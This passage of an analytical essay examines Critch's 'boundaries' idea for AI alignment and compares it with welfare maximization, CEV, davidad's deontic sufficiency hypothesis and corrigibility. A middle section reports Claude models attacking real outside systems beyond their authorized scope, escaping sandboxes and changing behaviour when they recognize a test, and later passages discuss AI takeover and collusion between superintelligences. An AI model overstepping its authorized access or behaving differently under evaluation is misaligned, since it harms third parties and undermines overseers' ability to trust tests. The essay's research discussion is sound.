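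Critch places his idea between pure consequentialism and rule consequentialism, which selects rules for their good results and then judges actions by the rules. He originally added that effective altruists sometimes call rule consequentialism "integrity for consequentialists", but deleted the remark after Filan corrected him. In Filan's reading, the main essay on integrity for consequentialists recommends actions that would have good consequences if other people knew you were going to choose them. This idea gives a consequentialist reason for staying within a scope, because customers would stop letting electricians in if they knew that electricians used customers' email accounts whenever it seemed helpful.

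Critch thinks it would be a mistake to combine the goal and the scope into a single objective function, though he says it may be tempting. He hopes to explain why in terms of boundaries, and the post contains no separate argument for the claim. The claim is worth testing because a penalty for going out of scope is the obvious thing for an engineer to try. Let *G* be the value of what the agent achieves, *S* the size of its out-of-scope effects, and λ the penalty per unit of *S*. The agent then maximizes *G* − λ*S*.

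If the penalty for violating a boundary is fixed, a large enough gain can always outweigh it. But raising the penalty also rules out the small crossings that people welcome. In the invented example below, the customer tolerates crossings of size 1 but no larger, and *G* counts only the value added beyond the repair itself.

| The electrician's choice | *G* | *S* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
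| Make a friendly joke | 1 | 1 | 1 − λ |
| Order parts from the customer's email account | 10 | 2 | 10 − 2λ |

The joke is the best choice within the customer's limits. But the email scores higher than the joke if λ is below 9, and silence scores higher if λ is above 1. Every value of λ falls into at least one of these ranges, so the joke never scores highest. A penalty that jumped sharply once *S* passed 1 would fix this case, so the example counts against using a fixed λ, not against every possible objective function.

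Another problem is that an agent penalized for all its out-of-scope effects has to predict them, so the electrician would have to study the customer's correspondence to work out how bad it would be to interfere with it. Critch's scope avoids this because it also limits what the agent thinks about. A further problem is that if the penalty disappears once the customer consents, the electrician can raise the score by pestering her until she does. For a scoped agent, campaigning for a wider scope would itself be out of scope.

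A single function could score the agent's whole history, including its thoughts and how it obtained consent, and so rank the joke first and forbid the pestering. Critch's refusal therefore holds up better as design advice than as a claim of mathematical impossibility. Whoever wrote the function would first have to specify the scope, and an agent that maximized the function by comparing every plan would still examine the forbidden ones.

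Limiting what an agent thinks about can make it miss dangers. An electrician who considers only wiring might cut the power to a patient's breathing machine. A safe scope therefore has to include some duty to notice dangers outside the work, which weakens the limit on reasoning. Critch also leaves open where scopes come from. He writes that research on natural boundaries could help to the extent that scopes are natural boundaries. But two electricians can face identical wiring under different contracts, and what each may do depends on what the customer agreed to. An observer couldn't determine that from the flow of information through the house.

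### Enough, too much and what would have happened

Critch also pairs mild optimization with impact regularization. Mild optimization is the problem of designing an AI that does no more than it has to. He describes this as knowing when the work is "enough", which usually means enough to keep some living system functioning, such as enough food for a person or enough highway repairs to protect cars and the people in them. Impact regularization is the problem of defining "change to the environment" so that designers can penalize harmful side effects. He describes this as knowing when the work is "too much", which often means that it violates a living system's boundary, for example by invading someone's privacy or moving a company's money without permission.

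Boundaries give designers a reference point that a bare count of changes lacks, because they distinguish burgling a house from rearranging a sandpit. But they don't fully account for Critch's example of a beautiful park destroyed for a road. An ugly vacant lot has a boundary too, so the park's boundary doesn't explain why its beauty makes the loss worse. Respecting boundaries can also conflict with producing good outcomes, as when the only way to make a road safe is to build across someone's garden.

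The last group concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened if an AI had chosen differently. In Critch's definition of a living system, the active boundary carries the system's actions, so that is the part to change when imagining a different choice. He tests this on the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two identical reasoners each serve one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Each twin gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but because they reason identically, they will both confess or both stay silent. Critch argues that no Markov blanket makes one twin independent of the other, so for this decision each should treat the pair as a single organism. Each would then stay silent, as Yudkowsky's functional decision theory also recommends.

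The formulas in Part 3a do not obviously support this. If a twin's present state fully determines her choice, someone who knows that state can predict the choice perfectly, and learning about the other twin doesn't improve the prediction. Infiltration is then zero. Exfiltration is also zero if the rest of the world is equally predictable, so each twin has an intact boundary by Critch's measure. Someone has to decide first that the twins count as one, which is close to what decision theorists disagree about.

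One commenter applied boundaries to another problem about counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Harm* defines harm by comparing what someone did with a default action, but gives no general method for finding the default. If a man has a heart attack, a doctor who does nothing may have harmed him, but a mule farmer who fails to save him has not. The commenter proposed that the default is to mind one's own business, because nobody can count on forcing others to do what they haven't agreed to. Agreements add duties, such as the doctor's duty to a patient. To cover laws that require everyone to help in an emergency, the commenter says that people "agree" to them by living in a society. If agreement is defined that loosely, the law would determine much of the default. Still, this is a specific proposal for filling a gap in an existing definition, and few of the other redescriptions include one.

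### Whether current agents keep within scope

AI agents now work independently enough to provide evidence about scope. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In some cases the models tried to stop, and one broke off its attack once it identified its environment as real. None pursued any goal beyond the exercise. In Critch's terms, they overstepped the scope while keeping to the goal.

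However, none of the instructions specified which systems belonged to the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the task. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. But Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

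These incidents support Critch's advice about boxing. Anthropic believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Telling the models that they were in a box did not contain them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in its tests of Mythos 5, so no misconfiguration was involved. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model still went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases, including one in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

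Newer models do better in tests. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is less likely to break out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) deliberately tempted recent Claude models, which still reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models.

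Such results may not carry over fully to real work, because the models often recognize a test. In Claude's constitution, which sets out how the model should behave, Anthropic asks it to act consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that, in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's reviewing system judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. Cheema also complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

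For all these results, the testers counted how often a model went beyond what someone had authorized, which required knowing what the instructions allowed. They did not measure boundaries in bits, the unit Critch uses.

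## Respecting boundaries compared with maximizing values or welfare

The invented case below illustrates how the targets differ. The answers are inferences from each target's definition, not claims by Critch.

Ruth, a competent woman of 70, has a disease that will kill her within months. A treatment would probably give her five more years. She understands this and refuses. An AI that runs her hospital could treat her anyway.

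| The AI's target | Ruth is awake and refuses | Ruth is unconscious and left no instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize welfare | Treats her if the gain exceeds the cost of forcing her | Treats her |
| Satisfy present preferences | Leaves her alone, unless other people's preferences outweigh hers | Guesses from her other preferences |
| Follow CEV | Probably leaves her alone | Probably treats her, unless she would have refused |
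| Respect boundaries | Leaves her alone, however large the gain | Leaves her alone, unless an accepted rule presumes her consent |

Suppose each of the five extra years is worth 10 units of well-being to Ruth, and forced treatment reduces her well-being by 20. Treating her gains 5 × 10 − 20 = 30 units, so a welfare maximizer treats her. It would not treat her if other patients would hear about it, avoid hospitals, and lose more than 30 units in total. But then the AI leaves Ruth alone only because of how other patients would react, and it could avoid that reaction by treating her in secret.

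An AI that satisfies present preferences has to decide whose preferences count. If it adds up everyone's, three children who desperately want their mother, Ruth, to live could outweigh her own preference. It could also satisfy the whole family by pressuring Ruth until she changes her mind.

Ruth's reasons for refusing matter under CEV, whereas an AI that respects boundaries does not need to know them. If she refuses because she wrongly believes the treatment would blind her, a better-informed Ruth would accept it, much as Fred would ask for box B. But since Yudkowsky expected CEV to include the human wish for freedom, the AI would probably correct her mistake and accept her answer. Under CEV, her protection depends on the AI extrapolating correctly, which she cannot check.

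This advantage shrinks when Ruth is unconscious. A needle still crosses her skin, but she can neither agree nor object. Doctors usually presume consent in an emergency because most patients would want to be saved, and a boundary protocol could do the same. It would no longer be independent of preferences, because it would rely on a small extrapolation of what people want.

### When an institution's boundary conflicts with a member's

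Critch counts workplaces and countries as living systems, so one boundary can lie inside another. If a nurse sends a regulator copies of records showing that her clinic hid several deaths, she carries information across the clinic's boundary without its consent. To stop her, the managers would have to read her private messages, which would cross her boundary. A welfare maximizer would compare the results, and under CEV the decision would depend on what humanity would want on reflection. Critch gives no rule for deciding which boundary takes priority.

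In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith (2024) treats national borders as boundaries but thinks some human-rights abuses justify crossing them, often because doing so prevents another violation inside. By the same reasoning, a nurse may break a clinic's confidentiality to protect its patients. The commenter tailcalled objected that boundaries alone cannot support such judgements. Parents decide what their children eat, send them to school and have them vaccinated, and tailcalled argued that it is hard to explain in terms of boundaries why these acts differ from sexual abuse. The commenter wrote that people mostly distinguish them by harm. If so, an AI that guards boundaries inside families also needs some account of welfare.

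### The case for a more modest target

Vladimir Nesov, who commented on Part 1, later made the most direct argument for boundaries as a target. He distinguishes valuing people from valuing their continued, self-directed lives. An AI with only the second attitude would leave existing people alone, as humans might leave aliens alone without liking them or giving them the universe. It would have no reason to create more people or improve existing ones.

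Nesov calls this a larger target than human preferences, and so easier to hit. He admits that it "leaves value on the table", which in Ruth's case could mean losing five years she would have been glad to have. His comment on Critch's Part 1 implies that an AI that must respect boundaries might even have to give up the best outcome for humanity. But he thinks such an AI might give people time to design something better by protecting them from badly aimed maximizers.

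Davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), turned a similar hope into a conjecture, the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. He imagines a model that predicts how the world would develop over a limited period if an AI followed a given plan. The hypothesis is that there are features of these predicted histories, understandable to humans and scored from minus infinity up to 0, with two properties. If all the scores are near 0, humanity very probably survives, and it is feasible to keep them at 0. Davidad thinks boundaries could supply a suitable property *Q*, which would fit into this chain:

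all principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ *Q* ⇒ don't kill everyone.

*Q* requires less than full human values but enough for survival. *Safety first* (2024), a short explanation of the hypothesis, gives the analogy that someone who understands nothing about music can still know their hearing is safe if the volume stays below 80 decibels.

The two arrows are hard to satisfy together. The left one requires that *Q* never forbid anything that humanity's extrapolated principles demand. A strict ban on crossing boundaries fails this test if those principles demand that doctors save unconscious strangers. Designers could add exceptions, but they would have to base them on human values, and every exception gives a clever AI another way to cause harm, which weakens the right arrow. How long *Q* has to work also matters. According to the explanation quoted in *Safety first*, davidad hopes for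 a few weeks of safety, and people should not rely on a partial solution for decades. His draft, which he now calls largely outdated, allowed the first system to run for "some number of decades".

### Critch's nearest statements

Critch comes closest to discussing welfare maximization in Part 2 of his series, which is about effective altruism. Effective altruists often choose problems by their importance, neglectedness and tractability (how far extra effort would help). Critch suggests replacing "tractability" with a word like "approachability", because outsiders have to deal with a social system's boundaries and should not just treat it like an illness. He also notes that a "pivotal act", in which one institution makes the world safer by itself, would violate many boundaries. In Part 2 he wants boundaries to be considered alongside beliefs and values, a weaker claim than the one in Part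 3b.

In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), Critch asks which norms civilizations could agree on by reasoning about one another, even if they never make contact. He expects respect for boundaries to be among them. He defines this as approaching a boundary only in ways that depend on the consent of whoever is on the other side. For example, if I let you affect my beliefs, you should give me beliefs that are true and helpful. This norm rules out the convincing lie that his definition in Part 3a allows. But deciding what is "helpful" requires a view of what is good for the other person. Critch doubts that AI systems would discover and obey such norms automatically, and says the essay does not solve AI safety.

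One reader asked why civilizations would not simply merge their utility functions. Critch replied in the comments on *Acausal normalcy* that they would first have to decide how to merge, and with whom. A partner might have turned itself into a "utility monster", exaggerating its preferences to exploit the merger. Suppose two parties divide one unit of a resource. The monster values its share *x* at 1,000*x*, and the other party values the rest at 1 − *x*. The sum 1,000*x* + (1 − *x*) is highest when the monster takes everything. With both fallbacks at zero, Nash's rule maximizes the product 1,000*x*(1 − *x*), which is highest at an even split, whatever positive number replaces 1,000.

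Critch cites Scott Garrabrant's remark that multiplying is more like having a boundary and adding is more like not having one. The example shows that adding up welfare can leave people exposed to whoever reports the strongest feelings. But it doesn't show that boundaries are more basic than utilities, because multiplying is also a way to combine utilities. A reviewer found the role of boundaries somewhat plausible but thought Critch offered little compelling mathematics for it.

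### Replies from defenders of other targets

One reader asked Nesov why leaving people alone would not already be part of CEV. Roger Dearnaley made a similar point in reply to Carlsmith, arguing that CEV would include people's freedom to do as they like in their own homes because they value it. Nesov agrees that CEV probably implies respect for boundaries, but he argues that an AI can learn this part without the rest, and that humanity might survive even if the rest went wrong.

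CEV's design can also include boundaries. Nesov suggests that each person's values could count for more within that person's own boundary, much as private property and national borders give people more control over some things than others. This would partly answer a critic who commented on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024). The critic fears that a few fanatics who want heretics to suffer could dominate a CEV that acts for humanity as a group. A boundary around a person's body and mind would not save them, because an AI that wanted to hurt them could create minds they care about and torture those instead. The critic would give each person real influence over any preferences the AI adopts about them, which such a boundary doesn't do.

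Respecting boundaries and pursuing CEV are also less opposed than they seem, because CEV's defenders do not propose it for a first AI. Yudkowsky has described it as too complicated for that. Boundaries could come first and CEV later, as Nesov and davidad envision.

Corrigibility is a more direct competitor to boundaries as the first target for alignment. One commenter told Nesov that it would be an even easier target, and that fixing boundaries would mean deciding the future for later generations. Nesov answered that boundaries do little harm if alignment goes well, because people can still build a corrigible AI within them, and that they matter most if corrigibility fails and a somewhat misaligned AI takes over most of the universe. This is a good argument for having both, but it assumes that a training process that failed to produce corrigibility would still produce respect for boundaries.

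Other writers have proposed targets that also avoid maximizing human values. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that alignment is about "robust reasonable compliance", not about loving humanity. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, an essay inspired by Carlsmith's series, calls for a collective effort to keep the goals of advanced AI narrow, so that the future stays open and pluralistic. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should, among other aims, honour existing boundaries and institutions, and generally favour autonomy over welfare when a legal activity endangers only the person who chooses it. Claude must therefore still weigh autonomy against welfare, whereas a strict boundary would decide such cases without any weighing.

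Some of Nesov's readers objected to his relying on Critch. One had read the whole series and was still confused, and another called it philosophical speculation. A defender replied that nobody has a rigorous theory of human values either, and that the everyday idea of respecting people's autonomy was enough for Nesov's point. This is a fair defense of Nesov, but it helps davidad less, because his plan needs a property precise enough for a computer to check.

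### Whether leaving people alone is enough

Davidad does not think so. Lakin's *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare bones morality* (2023) quotes an account of his plan in which the AI could prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but probably not from cancer. Cancer grows inside the body, so fighting it would conflict with preserving the boundary. A patient could consent to treatment, but the boundary rule does not oblige the AI to offer any.

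A commenter on *Agent membranes* tested the idea with a list of cases, and davidad answered them. In his view, withholding a cure from a dying person is definitely not a violation, because failing to help leaves things as they would have been without you. Destroying all of someone's food is "almost surely not" a violation. Enclosing someone's house in concrete probably is, because a normal model of the person, which assumes they can walk down the street, would then predict badly. Davidad concluded that an AI would also need a handful of positive goals, such as providing food and clean water and keeping the air breathable. He called manipulative advertising a weak point and suggested that superhuman systems might have to be forbidden to communicate with people at all.

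The positive goals deal with famine but not with every kind of dependence. A commenter on Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) imagined an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to do so, then stops and lets them die without ever touching anyone. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft, and so a violation. This reply works only if the AI made such a promise and someone can still enforce it.

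Jan Kulveit, who had criticized Part 1, and his colleagues describe a slower danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed human work and participation. As AI replaces people in these roles, the institutions may stop responding to human interests, even if no AI plans a takeover. Each step could be voluntary, such as a firm buying software, a customer picking a cheaper service or a ministry automating an office. A rule that checks each step for consent could approve all of them, even if people end up with little control over their future. Meeting Davidad's list of positive goals could keep people fed and healthy without giving them back any power.

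In their dialogue, Lakin and davidad touched on a possible remedy, though davidad said he had not thought much about it. He would like an AI to use boundaries to identify humans and then treat them as players in a cooperative game, even if it could predict them well enough to treat them as part of the environment. This would require the AI to give people a continuing say, which goes well beyond leaving them alone.

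### Guarding boundaries or minding one's own business

An AI can respect boundaries by not violating any itself, or it can stop others from violating them. If Ruth's son tries to force the treatment on her, only the second kind of AI intervenes.

Davidad wants a "night watchman" once the immediate danger from AI has passed. This would be a single dominant AI that guarantees everyone basic security and does nothing more. He took the term from the philosopher Robert Nozick, whose *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a state limited to protecting people from force, theft and fraud and enforcing contracts. Davidad believes the watchman must be able to threaten force credibly where powerful new AIs may appear, and he accepts that everyone loses if it ever malfunctions.

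As *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare bones morality* records, davidad would have the watchman maximize

*U* = the lowest value of *b*ᵢ or *r*ᵢ for any citizen *i*,

where *b*ᵢ falls below 0 as others violate the citizen's boundaries and *r*ᵢ falls below 0 as the citizen's access to natural resources drops below a basic level. No benefit can raise the score above 0, so the watchman gains nothing by forcing treatment on Ruth. This is a clear difference from adding up welfare. But the score depends entirely on whoever is worst off. If one citizen is stuck at −10 and the watchman cannot help, it can push everyone else down to −9 without lowering *U*. It would also accept a violation of −1 against each of a million people, such as constant surveillance, to raise one person from −2 to −1. A rule that went on to compare the second-worst-off citizen, then the third, would fix the first problem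 but not the second.

Nozick saw a related danger in making it a goal to minimize violations of rights, which he called a "utilitarianism of rights", instead of treating rights as a constraint against committing violations. The goal would allow an official to frame an innocent man to prevent a riot that would kill ten people, while the constraint would forbid it. Lakin faced the same choice when a commenter asked about killing Hitler in 1940. He wondered whether the theory would have to minimize net violations, and disliked how close this came to utilitarianism.

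Lakin disagrees with davidad's proposal for a guardian AI. The alternative is an AI that minds its own business. This is closer to the approach of Mark Miller, a computer security researcher who, as Lakin understands him, thinks safety comes from good defences rather than an absence of threats. Such an AI needs no power over anyone, so its failures do less damage. But it offers no protection from other AIs, which was Nesov's main reason for wanting boundaries. Tailcalled raised two further problems that apply mostly to a guardian. People would learn to describe whatever they wanted as a boundary violation, and someone could mass-produce the simplest beings that qualify for protection to claim more of it.

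### Whether a boundary-respecting AI would be strong enough

Carlsmith argues that human ethics already contains an alternative to maximizing. A hypothetical AI that maximizes paperclips and a strict utilitarian that maximizes pleasure would both use people's atoms for something else. Liberal societies instead let people with very different values live side by side. Carlsmith imagines law-abiding citizens who love paperclips and fill their own garages with them, and sees no reason for anyone to interfere.

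Carlsmith then supposes that these citizens honestly earn most of the world's wealth and use it to turn distant galaxies into paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but a different kind of wrong from killing people and taking their property. Respect for boundaries rules out the killing but leaves the use of the galaxies to fair competition. Nesov admits that this approach gives up the value lost to such waste, which on Carlsmith's view could be most of the value in the future.

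In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes listed reasons why some people expect such a future to be unlikely. One is the belief that only a pure consequentialist, which cares solely about the distant future of the universe, could be powerful enough to invent technology and improve itself. Byrnes rejects this because humans invent things and also care about norms. He takes more seriously the weaker claim that a pure consequentialist may outcompete an AI that always respects boundaries, because it can keep a good reputation when that is useful and break the rules when nobody can catch it. Other reasons are that attack may become easier than defence, and that an AI that wants allies can copy itself, so it may have less need to treat others well. Byrnes takes no firm position on how much these pressures will matter.

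Byrnes noted an exception if AIs could read each other's source code, but doubted that one AI could prove to another which code it was really running. Carl Shulman answered that two AIs could openly build a third to enforce their agreement, then gradually hand over their resources to it. Humans could not easily join such an arrangement, and Davidad lists their exclusion from bargains between superintelligences as a core safety problem. He would avoid such bargains by confining the most capable systems and accepting only plans for limited tasks from them, where people can verify that the plans do not violate human boundaries.
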